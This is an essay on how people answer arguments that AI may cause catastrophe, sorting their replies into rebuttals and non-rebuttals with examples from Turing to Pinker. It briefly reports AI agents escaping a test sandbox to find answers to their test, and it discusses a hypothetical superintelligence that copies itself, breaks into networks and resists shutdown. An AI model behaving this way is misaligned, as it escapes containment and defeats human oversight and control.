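# How people respond to arguments that technology will bring catastrophe

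## What is the difference between resisting a conclusion and disagreeing with it?

In the second half of the twentieth century, the best-known arguments that a technology may bring catastrophe concerned nuclear weapons. More recently they have concerned artificial intelligence (AI), and some pioneers of the field, such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have made them. Many listeners disagree and say which step they think is wrong. Others resist the conclusion without naming a faulty step. They ask what the speaker stands to gain, bring up a more urgent problem, call the outcome inevitable, or agree and go on with their day. Psychologists, sociologists and philosophers have studied such responses, mostly to other kinds of bad news, such as illness, war and atrocities.

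A person disagrees with a conclusion if she thinks it is false, or less likely than the speaker does. Resistance concerns how she arrived at her position. She avoids accepting the conclusion because it is unwelcome, and she would have treated the same evidence differently if it had supported a more pleasant one. A person can do both at once, and the two can look identical from the outside, so whether she names a faulty step in the argument is not enough to tell them apart.

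### A four-step argument about AI

The distinction is easier to see with a particular argument in view. This one has four steps:

1. Within decades, people will be able to build AI systems that outdo people at nearly all important work.
2. Competition will lead companies or states to build such systems and to give them wide powers.
3. It is hard to make such systems pursue what their makers intend.
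4. Failures could remove human control for good.

So there is a substantial chance of catastrophe.

This is a shorter version of an argument similar to one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction or an equally permanent loss. He gave each premise a rough probability, conditional on the ones before it, and arrived at about 5% for the whole, a chance he called "disturbingly substantive". In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

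His method shows that people can accept an argument to different degrees. Someone who gives each of six such premises a probability of 80% ends up giving the conclusion about 26%, while someone who gives each of them 60% ends up below 5%. They disagree a good deal about the danger, yet neither could point to a broken step in the argument, because there isn't one. They differ only in how likely they think each premise is.

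### Rebuttals and non-rebuttals

A rebuttal is a reply that gives a reason to doubt a premise, the inference or the conclusion of an argument.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) attacks a premise of Carlsmith's argument. He notes that a critic could doubt that anyone will be able to build powerful enough systems, ask what "disempowerment" means and whether the worst kind will happen, or deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. His own target is instrumental convergence, roughly the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. He separates this into claims of increasing strength: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest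 claim, but the evidence people offer mostly supports the weakest. For example, Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

In the four-step version, his objection falls between steps 3 and 4. He grants that AI systems will probably have somewhat wrong goals, such as valuing green tea slightly too much, and asks for the argument that their goals will be wrong enough for humans to lose control. Some of his evidence is weak. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it answered no, with sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can produce the right reasons, but it is weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do with real powers. His objection is still a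 rebuttal despite this weakness. He claims to have shown only that the leading defences of the strong claim fail to establish it, not that AI is safe.

A critic can also accept every premise and dispute the inference, because the four premises support the conclusion without proving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes reasoning of this kind as rationally compelling but not deductively valid, meaning that the premises could all be true and the conclusion false. It gives an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. If a thing looks red, one may presume that it is red, until one learns that all the light in the room is red. The thing may well still be red, but its looking red no longer gives much reason to think so. Similarly, a critic of the argument about AI might grant that failures *could* remove human control but reply that smaller failures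 would come first and teach engineers how to prevent large ones. The step from "could" to "a substantial chance" then needs more support than the four premises supply.

Finally, a critic can offer an independent reason against the conclusion, such as the considered judgement of people with a good forecasting record. She does not have to know which step of the argument fails, but she needs grounds for thinking that one does.

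Logicians have narrower names for these moves. *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* (2017) describes a formal system, ASPIC+, in which attacking a premise is called "undermining", attacking an inference rule is called "undercutting", and only attacking the conclusion is called "rebutting". The everyday word "rebuttal" covers all three, and that broader sense is more useful for sorting what people say in conversation.

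A non-rebuttal is a reply that, even if true, leaves the premises, the inference and the conclusion as likely as before. A rebuttal, if true, would make the conclusion less likely. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the reply is true. Many non-rebuttals are true, and "Computers will never beat people at chess" was in its day a rebuttal of some predictions about computers, although it was false.

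Bayes' rule, which gives the way to update a probability on new evidence, makes the test more exact. In its odds form, the odds one should give a claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds one gave it before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the odds of sickness are 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. A patient who tests positive therefore has 3:4 odds of being sick, or a probability of about 43%. Among 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones would test positive, which gives the same odds.

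The same reasoning applies if the catastrophe replaces the sickness and the reply replaces the test result. A rebuttal has a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning it is more likely to be true if no catastrophe is coming than if one is. A non-rebuttal has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds of catastrophe unchanged. Eight replies to the four-step argument can be classified as follows.

| Reply | What changes if it is true | Kind |
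|---|---|---|
| "Progress will stall long before machines can do most important work." | Step 1 becomes less likely | Rebuttal |
| "A system that clever will understand what its makers meant, and do it." | Step 3 becomes less likely | Rebuttal |
| "Small failures will come first, and engineers will learn from them." | The inference becomes weaker | Rebuttal |
| "Forecasters with good records have read all this and think it very unlikely." | The conclusion becomes less likely, though no step stands out as wrong | Rebuttal |
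| "The people who say this are selling AI." | No step changes | Non-rebuttal |
| "AI is doing harm already, and we should deal with that." | No step changes | Non-rebuttal |
| "It's coming whatever anyone does." | Step 2 becomes, if anything, more likely | Non-rebuttal |
| "You're probably right. Shall we order?" | Nothing; the speaker has agreed | Non-rebuttal |

The remark about people who sell AI doesn't challenge any of the four steps, but it would matter to a listener who had been taking the speaker's word for one of them. "It's coming whatever anyone does" expresses fatalism and is a strange objection. If "it" means powerful AI, the objector has supported step 2, and if "it" means the catastrophe, she has accepted more than the argument was meant to show.

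The reply about present harms is probably the most respectable of the non-rebuttals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts as a formal argument, which concludes that talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with the real harms of today's AI. That may be true, and it would be a good reason to direct money and attention differently, but it isn't a claim about how likely a catastrophe is. People often combine it with claims that are about likelihood. The paper quotes an April 2024 interview in which the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell rebutted step 3 by saying she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. In the next sentence she added that the focus on existential threats draws attention away from what matters now, which doesn't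 address any step of the argument.

Some replies don't fit in the table because the same words can express either resistance or disagreement. One person may say "People have always predicted doom" to close the subject, with no particular predictions in mind. Another may mean that many arguments of this kind seemed just as persuasive in their day and turned out wrong. Her reply is a rebuttal, whether or not the historical record supports it, because she is appealing to a base rate, which is how often claims of a given kind have turned out true in the past. In terms of the medical test, she thinks healthy patients test positive almost as often as sick ones. If 90% of healthy patients tested positive too, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a positive result would leave the odds at 1:4, where they started. Likewise, a persuasive argument for doom should move her very little if people produce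 such arguments whether or not there is any danger. Whether a reply is resistance or disagreement depends on what the person means, and sometimes the only way to find out is to ask which predictions she is thinking of.

### The "heads in the sand" objection

Alan Turing (1950) listed objections to the idea that machines can think in the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test of whether they can. One, which he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, was that the "consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the matter at all. He thought we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and best of all *necessarily* superior, because then we can't lose our commanding position. He expected the feeling to be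 quite strong in intellectual people, because they value the power of thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it.

Turing did not think the objection substantial enough to need refuting. Consolation would be more appropriate, he wrote, and he suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls. Behind the joke there is a point about evidence. A refutation needs something to refute, and the objection consists of a fear and a hope, neither of which makes thinking machines any less likely. According to the encyclopedia article *Bayes' theorem*, Turing had in the early 1940s used his own name for the likelihood ratio, the "factor in favour of a proposition". Dread of an outcome adds nothing to that factor and takes nothing away. (It can if someone adds a premise. "It would be so dreadful that governments will forbid it" is a rebuttal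 of step 2, and a person might well have that in mind when she says only the first half.)

Turing guessed at people's motives for rejecting the idea of thinking machines, but he did not treat those guesses as answers to their arguments. He suspected that the theological objection, that God has given souls to people but not to machines, owed its popularity to people's wish to be superior. He still answered it on theological grounds, saying that it seemed to restrict the power of the Almighty, who could surely give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit. When critics said that a machine could never be kind, fall in love or do something really new, he suggested they thought so because every machine they had seen was ugly and built for one narrow purpose. He then discussed several of these supposed disabilities on their merits.

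### Cohen's three forms of denial

The most useful vocabulary for responses that fall short of disagreement comes from *States of Denial*, a sociologist's book about atrocities (Cohen, 2001). It examines what people do with the knowledge that others are suffering, and sorts denials by what the person denies.

In literal denial, a person denies the fact itself, for example by saying that there was no massacre. In interpretive denial, a person admits that something happened but disputes what it amounts to, as when an official says that prisoners underwent "moderate physical pressure" rather than torture. In implicatory denial, a person does not dispute the fact or its usual meaning but denies or plays down the psychological, political or moral implications. Cohen's example is a witness to a mugging on the underground who sees what is going on but denies any responsibility to step in.

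All three have counterparts in conversations about AI. A person may say that no AI system has ever disobeyed its makers, that one did but it was an ordinary software bug, or that the whole thing is very worrying and somebody ought to look into it. The fit is imperfect because Cohen wrote about past events, where records and witnesses could in principle settle what happened. The four-step argument is a forecast, so it can't be checked that way, and a person who flatly says "that won't happen" may just be making a different forecast.

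Even for atrocities, Cohen wrote, some denials are true and made in good faith, while others are lies. He was most interested in the cases in between, where a person seems both to know and not to know. Implicatory denials can also be justified. For example, it might be quite stupid to try to stop a mugging. He was more suspicious of people who know what they can and should do, have the means to do it and run no risk.

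He also described a "denial paradox". Calling someone's "I didn't know" a denial assumes that she did know; otherwise she was telling the truth. Similarly, anyone who says that a sceptic is in denial about the danger of AI assumes that the danger is real and that the sceptic has, at some level, taken it in, which is what the two of them disagree about.

This is why disagreement alone does not show that someone is resisting a conclusion. Resistance is a claim about how she reasons, and it needs its own evidence. Usually the claim is that her reasoning is motivated, meaning that her wish for a certain conclusion affects how she seeks or weighs evidence. She might, for instance, demand more proof of unwelcome conclusions than of welcome ones, a difference that psychologists have looked for in experiments. Her reply on its own shows very little. She may have seized on a good rebuttal because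 she was desperate for one, but the rebuttal is still good and the speaker should still answer it. Or she may have changed the subject because she went through the argument years ago, found it unconvincing and does not feel like doing it again.

Thorstad, for example, published a blog post in 2024 that Swoboda and colleagues used as one of their sources when they reconstructed the complaint about distraction. A reader who knew only their summary could have thought he preferred to talk about something else, but he has also written a detailed attack on one of the argument's main premises.

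## What do people say instead of rebutting the argument?

People who worry about AI have for years collected the replies they get. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, devoted much of a chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019) to them. Some people he describes deny the danger, some change the subject, and others begin with "Can't we just", as in "Can't we just switch it off?" Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI can't be controlled, published a longer list in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He and Vemir Ambartsoumean followed it with *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023).

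These lists are a good guide to what people say, but they don't reliably show whether those people are right, because the compilers had already made up their minds. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort sceptical views by the kind of mistaken thinking involved, which assumes that the views are mistaken. This is Cohen's denial paradox again. The lists also mix rebuttals with non-rebuttals. One of Russell's examples is the remark that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. It's silly, but it is a rebuttal, since the speaker offers a case in which superhuman ability did no harm. The reply "But what about the benefits of AI?" is much more sensible, but it doesn't dispute any of the argument's four steps.

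Swoboda and colleagues took more care. They restated three common replies from the popular press as arguments with numbered premises, then asked whether the premises hold. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so the team isn't neutral either. But they set out their reasoning in enough detail for a reader to check it.

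### "It distracts from present harms"

They reconstruct the complaint about distraction as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, it leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate on AI that doesn't exist yet.
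2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.

So talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms of today's AI.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Technology executives are prominent in policy discussions, but so are academics, politicians and civil society groups, and the authors think the executives owe their prominence to the power and resources they already had. Executives who dominated such discussions in the tobacco and energy industries typically played risks down. As for politicians, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several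 bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The authors conclude that the complaint is largely unsupported, though they grant that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning biased data, for example, might do nothing about existential risk.

Their evidence is thin in places. They rely heavily on a 2023 blog post for the claim that present harms have kept their share of attention. Even if bias and misinformation kept getting attention while talk of extinction grew, they might have gotten more without that talk.

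Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then measured people's concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

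This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and spend it all on extinction. It is weaker evidence against the version that Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed, which is mostly about executives and politicians. Legislatures have a limited number of days in session and must choose among issues, which people answering an online survey don't have to do. Reading a few headlines is also very different from reading them for years.

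Warnings of catastrophe could distract people from present harms and still be correct, but some people treat the two concerns as rival causes. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an emerging identity-based conflict between those most concerned about AI's existing harms and those most concerned about its future risks. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had supposed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms until he learned that the two communities "despise each other". Amid this hostility, a listener may hear "extinction is a real possibility" as "your work on bias doesn't matter", and respond to that instead.

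### "The real problem is people"

Another common reply is that AI is dangerous mainly because people are careless, gullible or malicious. Swoboda and colleagues call it the Argument from Human Frailty:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only because of human frailty, such as recklessness, selfishness or lack of foresight.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
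4. There are good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as an AI takeover.

So there is little need to devote significant resources to such scenarios.

The paper's main objection is to premise 5. Finding out which frailties matter may require studying takeover scenarios, and nobody has shown that the world can't both study them and work on reducing human frailty. The paper also questions premise 1, because several research groups might each behave sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could answer that failing to look at what the other groups were doing is a frailty too. But if every technological harm is put down to human frailty, then "reduce human frailty" doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The paper accepts that curbing ordinary human failings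 would prevent many serious harms, but doesn't find this a convincing reason to neglect takeover scenarios.

The argument is not a rebuttal, because its conclusion is about where to spend money. It even fits the four-step argument rather well, since a person who thinks human folly is the weak point has good reason to accept step 2, in which companies and states compete to build dangerous systems and give them wide powers. Experts who make this reply to journalists often add that misuse by a rogue politician is more likely than a takeover by a machine. But the two dangers can both be substantial, so this is a rebuttal only if the speaker also means that a takeover is unlikely, and gives a reason.

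### "We can always switch it off"

The third reconstruction is the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

1. Humanity would have to pass several checkpoints before a superintelligent AI could threaten it.
2. The checkpoints include building such an AI at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving the AI access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down when it becomes threatening.
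3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

So people are able to prevent the catastrophe by deciding well at these points.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has said that the way to deal with a Doomsday Computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would turn dangerous computers off, asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" By 2023 Schmidt was himself speaking of an existential risk from AI, though he seems to have had malicious people in mind.

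The reply that people would notice and intervene is a rebuttal, unlike the two above, because if it is right, failures would be much less likely to remove human control for good. Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. It would by definition greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, including planning and persuasion, so they expect it to copy itself, break into computer networks and prepare for any attempt to shut it down. Russell argues that a system needn't fear death to resist being shut down. A robot sent for coffee has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. Swoboda and colleagues find the earliest checkpoint more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system before building it and then agree not to build it. In 2023 no AI company joined the pause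 that the open letter asked for.

The case against the late checkpoints depends a good deal on defining the machine as better than us at nearly everything. A machine like that would also be better at avoiding the off switch, but a sceptic may doubt that any machine will be so much better at everything at once. The early checkpoint has a different weakness. The argument concludes that people are *able* to prevent a catastrophe, and someone who expects a catastrophe can agree with that, because road accidents still happen even though drivers are able to prevent most of them.

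### "It's science fiction" and "it's too early to worry"

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and author who teaches at Stanford, gave the reply about science fiction in 2026, when Mounk asked him in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents that were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment had broken out to search the internet for solutions to their test, coordinating with one another. Kaplan said he couldn't categorically rule out extinction by AI, but likened its chance to that of aliens landing tomorrow. He contrasted it with biological warfare and possibly nuclear war, called it "a made-up risk", and attributed it mainly to films and the entertainment industry.

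Kaplan's remark about films gives a reason to discount the public's anxiety, but not a reason to doubt any of the four steps. If decades of films would have frightened people about AI whether or not there was anything to fear, then the fact that many people are frightened is poor evidence of danger. But taking the remark as a reason to think the danger unreal would be a genetic fallacy, which means treating the origin of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true. Many people also learned from films that asteroids hit planets, which is true. Kaplan's comparison with aliens does concern how likely the outcome is, but in it he only gives his estimate. The agents that broke out are some evidence for step 3, that it's hard to make such systems pursue what their makers intend, whatever films anyone has seen. Mounk added that AI systems learn from text that includes all this science fiction,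 and some people fear that they may pick up ideas from it.

The best-known version of "it's too early" comes from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered in *Human Compatible* that when to start worrying depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the trouble arrives. If astronomers found that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to prepare.

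Someone who says "too early" may mean that machines won't do most important work for centuries, which is a rebuttal of step 1. Or she may mean that research done now would be useless, because nobody knows yet what the dangerous systems will look like. That is a serious point about research strategy, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely. The first claim has become harder to defend as AI systems have improved, and some sceptics no longer rely on it. Kaplan, for example, has argued that we may already have reached something like artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people.

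### Replies that accept the problem

Climate researchers have a longer record of such replies to work from. William Lamb and colleagues, in *Discourses of climate delay* (2020), left out people who deny that the climate is changing or that humans are the cause. They collected the arguments of people who accept all that and still put off action, and sorted them into four groups:

| Group | What people say about the climate | A counterpart about AI |
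|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | "Other countries emit far more than we do." | "If we don't build it, China will." |
| Push solutions that change little | "New technology will take care of it." | "The companies have safety teams." |
| Emphasise the downsides | "Cutting emissions will hurt the poor." | "Slowing down will delay cures for diseases." |
| Surrender | "It's too late to stop it." | "It's coming whatever anyone does." |

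Most of the eight are implicatory denials in Cohen's sense, and none is a straightforward denial of danger. Some may also be right, since cutting emissions badly can hurt the poor. Lamb and colleagues accept that people often make these arguments in good faith.

The comparison works for people who think AI may well cause a catastrophe and still find reasons to wait, but not for those who think the danger is small. "Delay" is a fair word for climate change because the evidence of warming is overwhelming, so the remaining dispute is about what to do. People in the AI dispute haven't agreed that a danger of this kind exists. Someone who says slowing down would delay cures may simply have weighed a likely benefit against a harm she thinks very unlikely.

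### The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that people who build AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

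The science writer Philip Ball described these events in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where the claims came from, and thought they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He thinks the proper response is to challenge the framing, and that arguing about the probabilities misses the point. He says the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand. It also presents technical progress as something like a law of nature, he says. In his account, those who promise wonders and those who predict doom both proclaim the technology's awesome power, while journalists ignore the critics or label them "sceptics".

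This criticism does not rebut the four-step argument. Even if the criticism is entirely true, and vain men with a product to sell have shaped the whole discussion, it may still be hard to make AI systems do what their makers intend.

But most of the coverage that Ball describes reported a researcher's resignation, a colleague's number and a Nobel laureate who found the number reasonable, and left out the four-step argument. A listener who hears only "more than 10%" has no premise to examine. The number is evidence for her only to the extent that Hubinger is in a position to know, so it is fair to ask whether working at an AI company makes someone a good judge of the risk of human extinction. Ball's reply addresses the evidence that journalists presented. Whether a speaker's interests should lower one's trust is a separate question.

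Ball is less convincing when he traces the fear to the industry. In his own Prospect article, he mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking to show that Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing new, but neither Bostrom nor Hawking was selling AI. He also mentions Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers.

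### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

In a much more detailed exchange the same month, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport, and instead explained in an open letter why he doubted the danger.

Pinker had been harsher in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), which quotes him as saying that those who fear extinction by AI share a bad habit of thought, "not to mention membership", with the rationalist and effective altruist movements. He said that they start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". The remark about membership doesn't address their argument. His objection to the assumptions begins to rebut it, because a conclusion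 that needs six premises is less likely than any one of them. To finish the rebuttal, he would have to say which assumptions are dubious and how dubious they are.

The 2026 letter is more specific and contains four arguments. Alexander quotes the first in full before answering it. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI, and finally an omniscient superintelligence. He says any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

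This is a rebuttal of step 1 and of the idea that a clever enough machine could do almost anything. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar, trivia and programming. If abilities rise together, it makes sense to call one system more intelligent than another. He also cites a 2017 spoof paper, which argued that machines can't become larger than humans because size has many dimensions (a snake is long but not tall), and writes that a cruise ship is "bigger than a human, no qualifications necessary."

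Alexander is right that people can rank two systems without a perfect theory of what they are ranking. Step 1 requires only that machines outdo people at nearly all important work, not that they be omniscient. But his reply is weaker against the second half of Pinker's argument. A machine that reasons brilliantly may still have to wait for the results of an experiment, which could slow it down or give people time to notice what it is doing. This matters most to the debate about checkpoints, where Swoboda and colleagues inferred from a superintelligence's intelligence alone that it could perform a long list of feats.

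Pinker also objects that the doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter from IT之家, says he makes this point about the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. He has made the point before. In a thread about an earlier exchange, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a reader quotes a line about "an alpha-male lust for domination" and says that Pinker hasn't understood the other side. The other side claims that power helps with almost any goal, so a machine could seek it without lusting for it, which is a fair answer. Others in the thread are surprised and saddened that he doesn't seem to know the core concepts, or suggest that he hasn't done the reading. These comments are also non-rebuttals, which people who fear AI make as readily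 as anyone else.

IT之家 also reports that Pinker admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. He thinks talk of doom doesn't help with any of this. That claim resembles the complaint about distraction, but it comes at the end of a letter full of reasons, so it would be odd to say he changed the subject.

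### How common are non-rebuttals?

Examples can't show how often people change the subject, because anyone can pick the ones that suit them. The nearest thing to a count is in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), though it counts something slightly different. It studies episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from April 2018 to March 2026, in which researchers, entrepreneurs and writers talk for two or three hours.

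Language models did nearly all the reading. At each stage, two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. They first summarised only what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. From the summaries they extracted conclusions and the premises behind them, and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. If an argument had a gap, the models filled it with the premise the speaker seemed to assume. Finally, they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that conflicted.

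The 209 conclusions on existential risk included 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral ones. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, and excluding 40 pairs in which both came from the same guest, left 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these (82%) as incompatible, and in all but 49 of those they also found at least one point on which the two arguments contradicted each other. The share of incompatible pairs was 37% for AI and jobs and 26% for AI and human relationships, where an optimist and a pessimist could often both be right.

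One pair is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Yampolskiy. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to three questions. Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? Could good AI systems stop the ones that go wrong? And does it matter that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, if there may be no second chance this time? Although the two men appeared in different episodes, they address the same questions.

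The other disputes about existential risk looked similar. Excluding those that would disappear if the two sides settled a more basic disagreement, about 40% were over causes, 26% over forecasts, 19% over present facts and 11% over values. The shares for causes and forecasts are well above what one would expect from how often the guests made such claims. The optimists' most common argument, made by ten guests, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Others argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm, because it is designed by people rather than by evolution. These are rebuttals of steps 1 and 3.

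This is evidence against the view that sceptics mostly change the subject, but it is weaker than it looks from the 82% figure. That figure is the share of opposed pairs whose conclusions can't both be true, not the share of replies that answer an argument, and most of the paired guests never spoke to each other. The method also hides changes of subject. The summaries leave out digressions, and if a guest responds to a question about extinction by talking about biased algorithms, the models are likely to file his answer under another topic.

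The data include a few responses that don't rebut the argument. In one, Ng concludes that talk of aligning advanced AI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The models first labeled this incompatible with the economist Paul Krugman's view that automation is no different in kind from past changes, but then found no premise on which the two men disagreed. Krugman was talking about how fast jobs are disappearing, and Ng about which problems deserve attention.

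Filling in unstated premises may make speakers look more logical than they were. About three quarters of the conclusions, across all topics, rest on at least one premise that the speaker didn't state. A guest who says "that's just science fiction" to move on could end up with an argument he never had in mind. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments only with the summaries, so they could not have noticed what the summaries had lost.

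The guests and the setting are also unusual. Many of the guests have defended their views in public for years, and the host keeps asking for their reasons, so it would be surprising if they had none. Someone who hears about human extinction from a friend over dinner has had no such practice, and may well end the conversation instead of answering the argument.

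## What happens when people are taken through the whole argument?

The podcast guests Koçak and colleagues compared had hours to explain themselves, but many arrived with settled views. Other researchers have given people an argument that AI is dangerous and checked whether they changed their minds. In some studies people read a few lines or a few pages, and in others they heard a talk or spent an hour with an interviewer. In the longest, they argued with each other for months.

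When someone's answers change, it is hard to tell why. A person may say 60% instead of 40% because the argument convinced her, because it feels rude to disagree with someone who has gone to such trouble, or because she has guessed what the researchers hope to find. If she took part because the subject already worried her, her reaction may also be a poor guide to other people's. The best way to account for politeness is to have a comparison group, picked at random, go through the same procedure with material that isn't meant to persuade, but few of these studies include such a group.

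### A few lines or a few pages

In August 2024, AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which gives each argument in a few numbered steps, followed by counterarguments. One argument is that AI will speed events up until people have no time to make meaningful choices, and that a future people don't choose is likely to be bad for them. A counterargument is that AI may also speed up the ways people take part in decisions.

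AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by two of the people who made the list, reports how about 570 members of the American public responded to the arguments, 500 of them in one main poll. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. In the main poll, 65% gave the same answer, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

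Some participants instead got a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production, introduced like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was the third worst at raising their probabilities of catastrophe. So "compelling" can't have meant much in this poll. People may have been polite or may not have read very carefully. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then cut their probability of catastrophe from 26% to zero.

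In an early round, the pollsters showed each argument with its counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their probability estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Someone who had assumed there was a powerful case behind the headlines could reasonably lower her estimate after reading a four-line argument and some decent objections. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall.

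The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. A reader's comment on the results suggests this was because participants who trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimates. The argument included the experts' estimate of around a 5% probability of extinction, while participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and found little or no effect. To check that one session could shift anyone's views at all, the researchers added a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Of 100 people who read it, 97 passed the comprehension tests. They came away with a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing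 can make AI safe.

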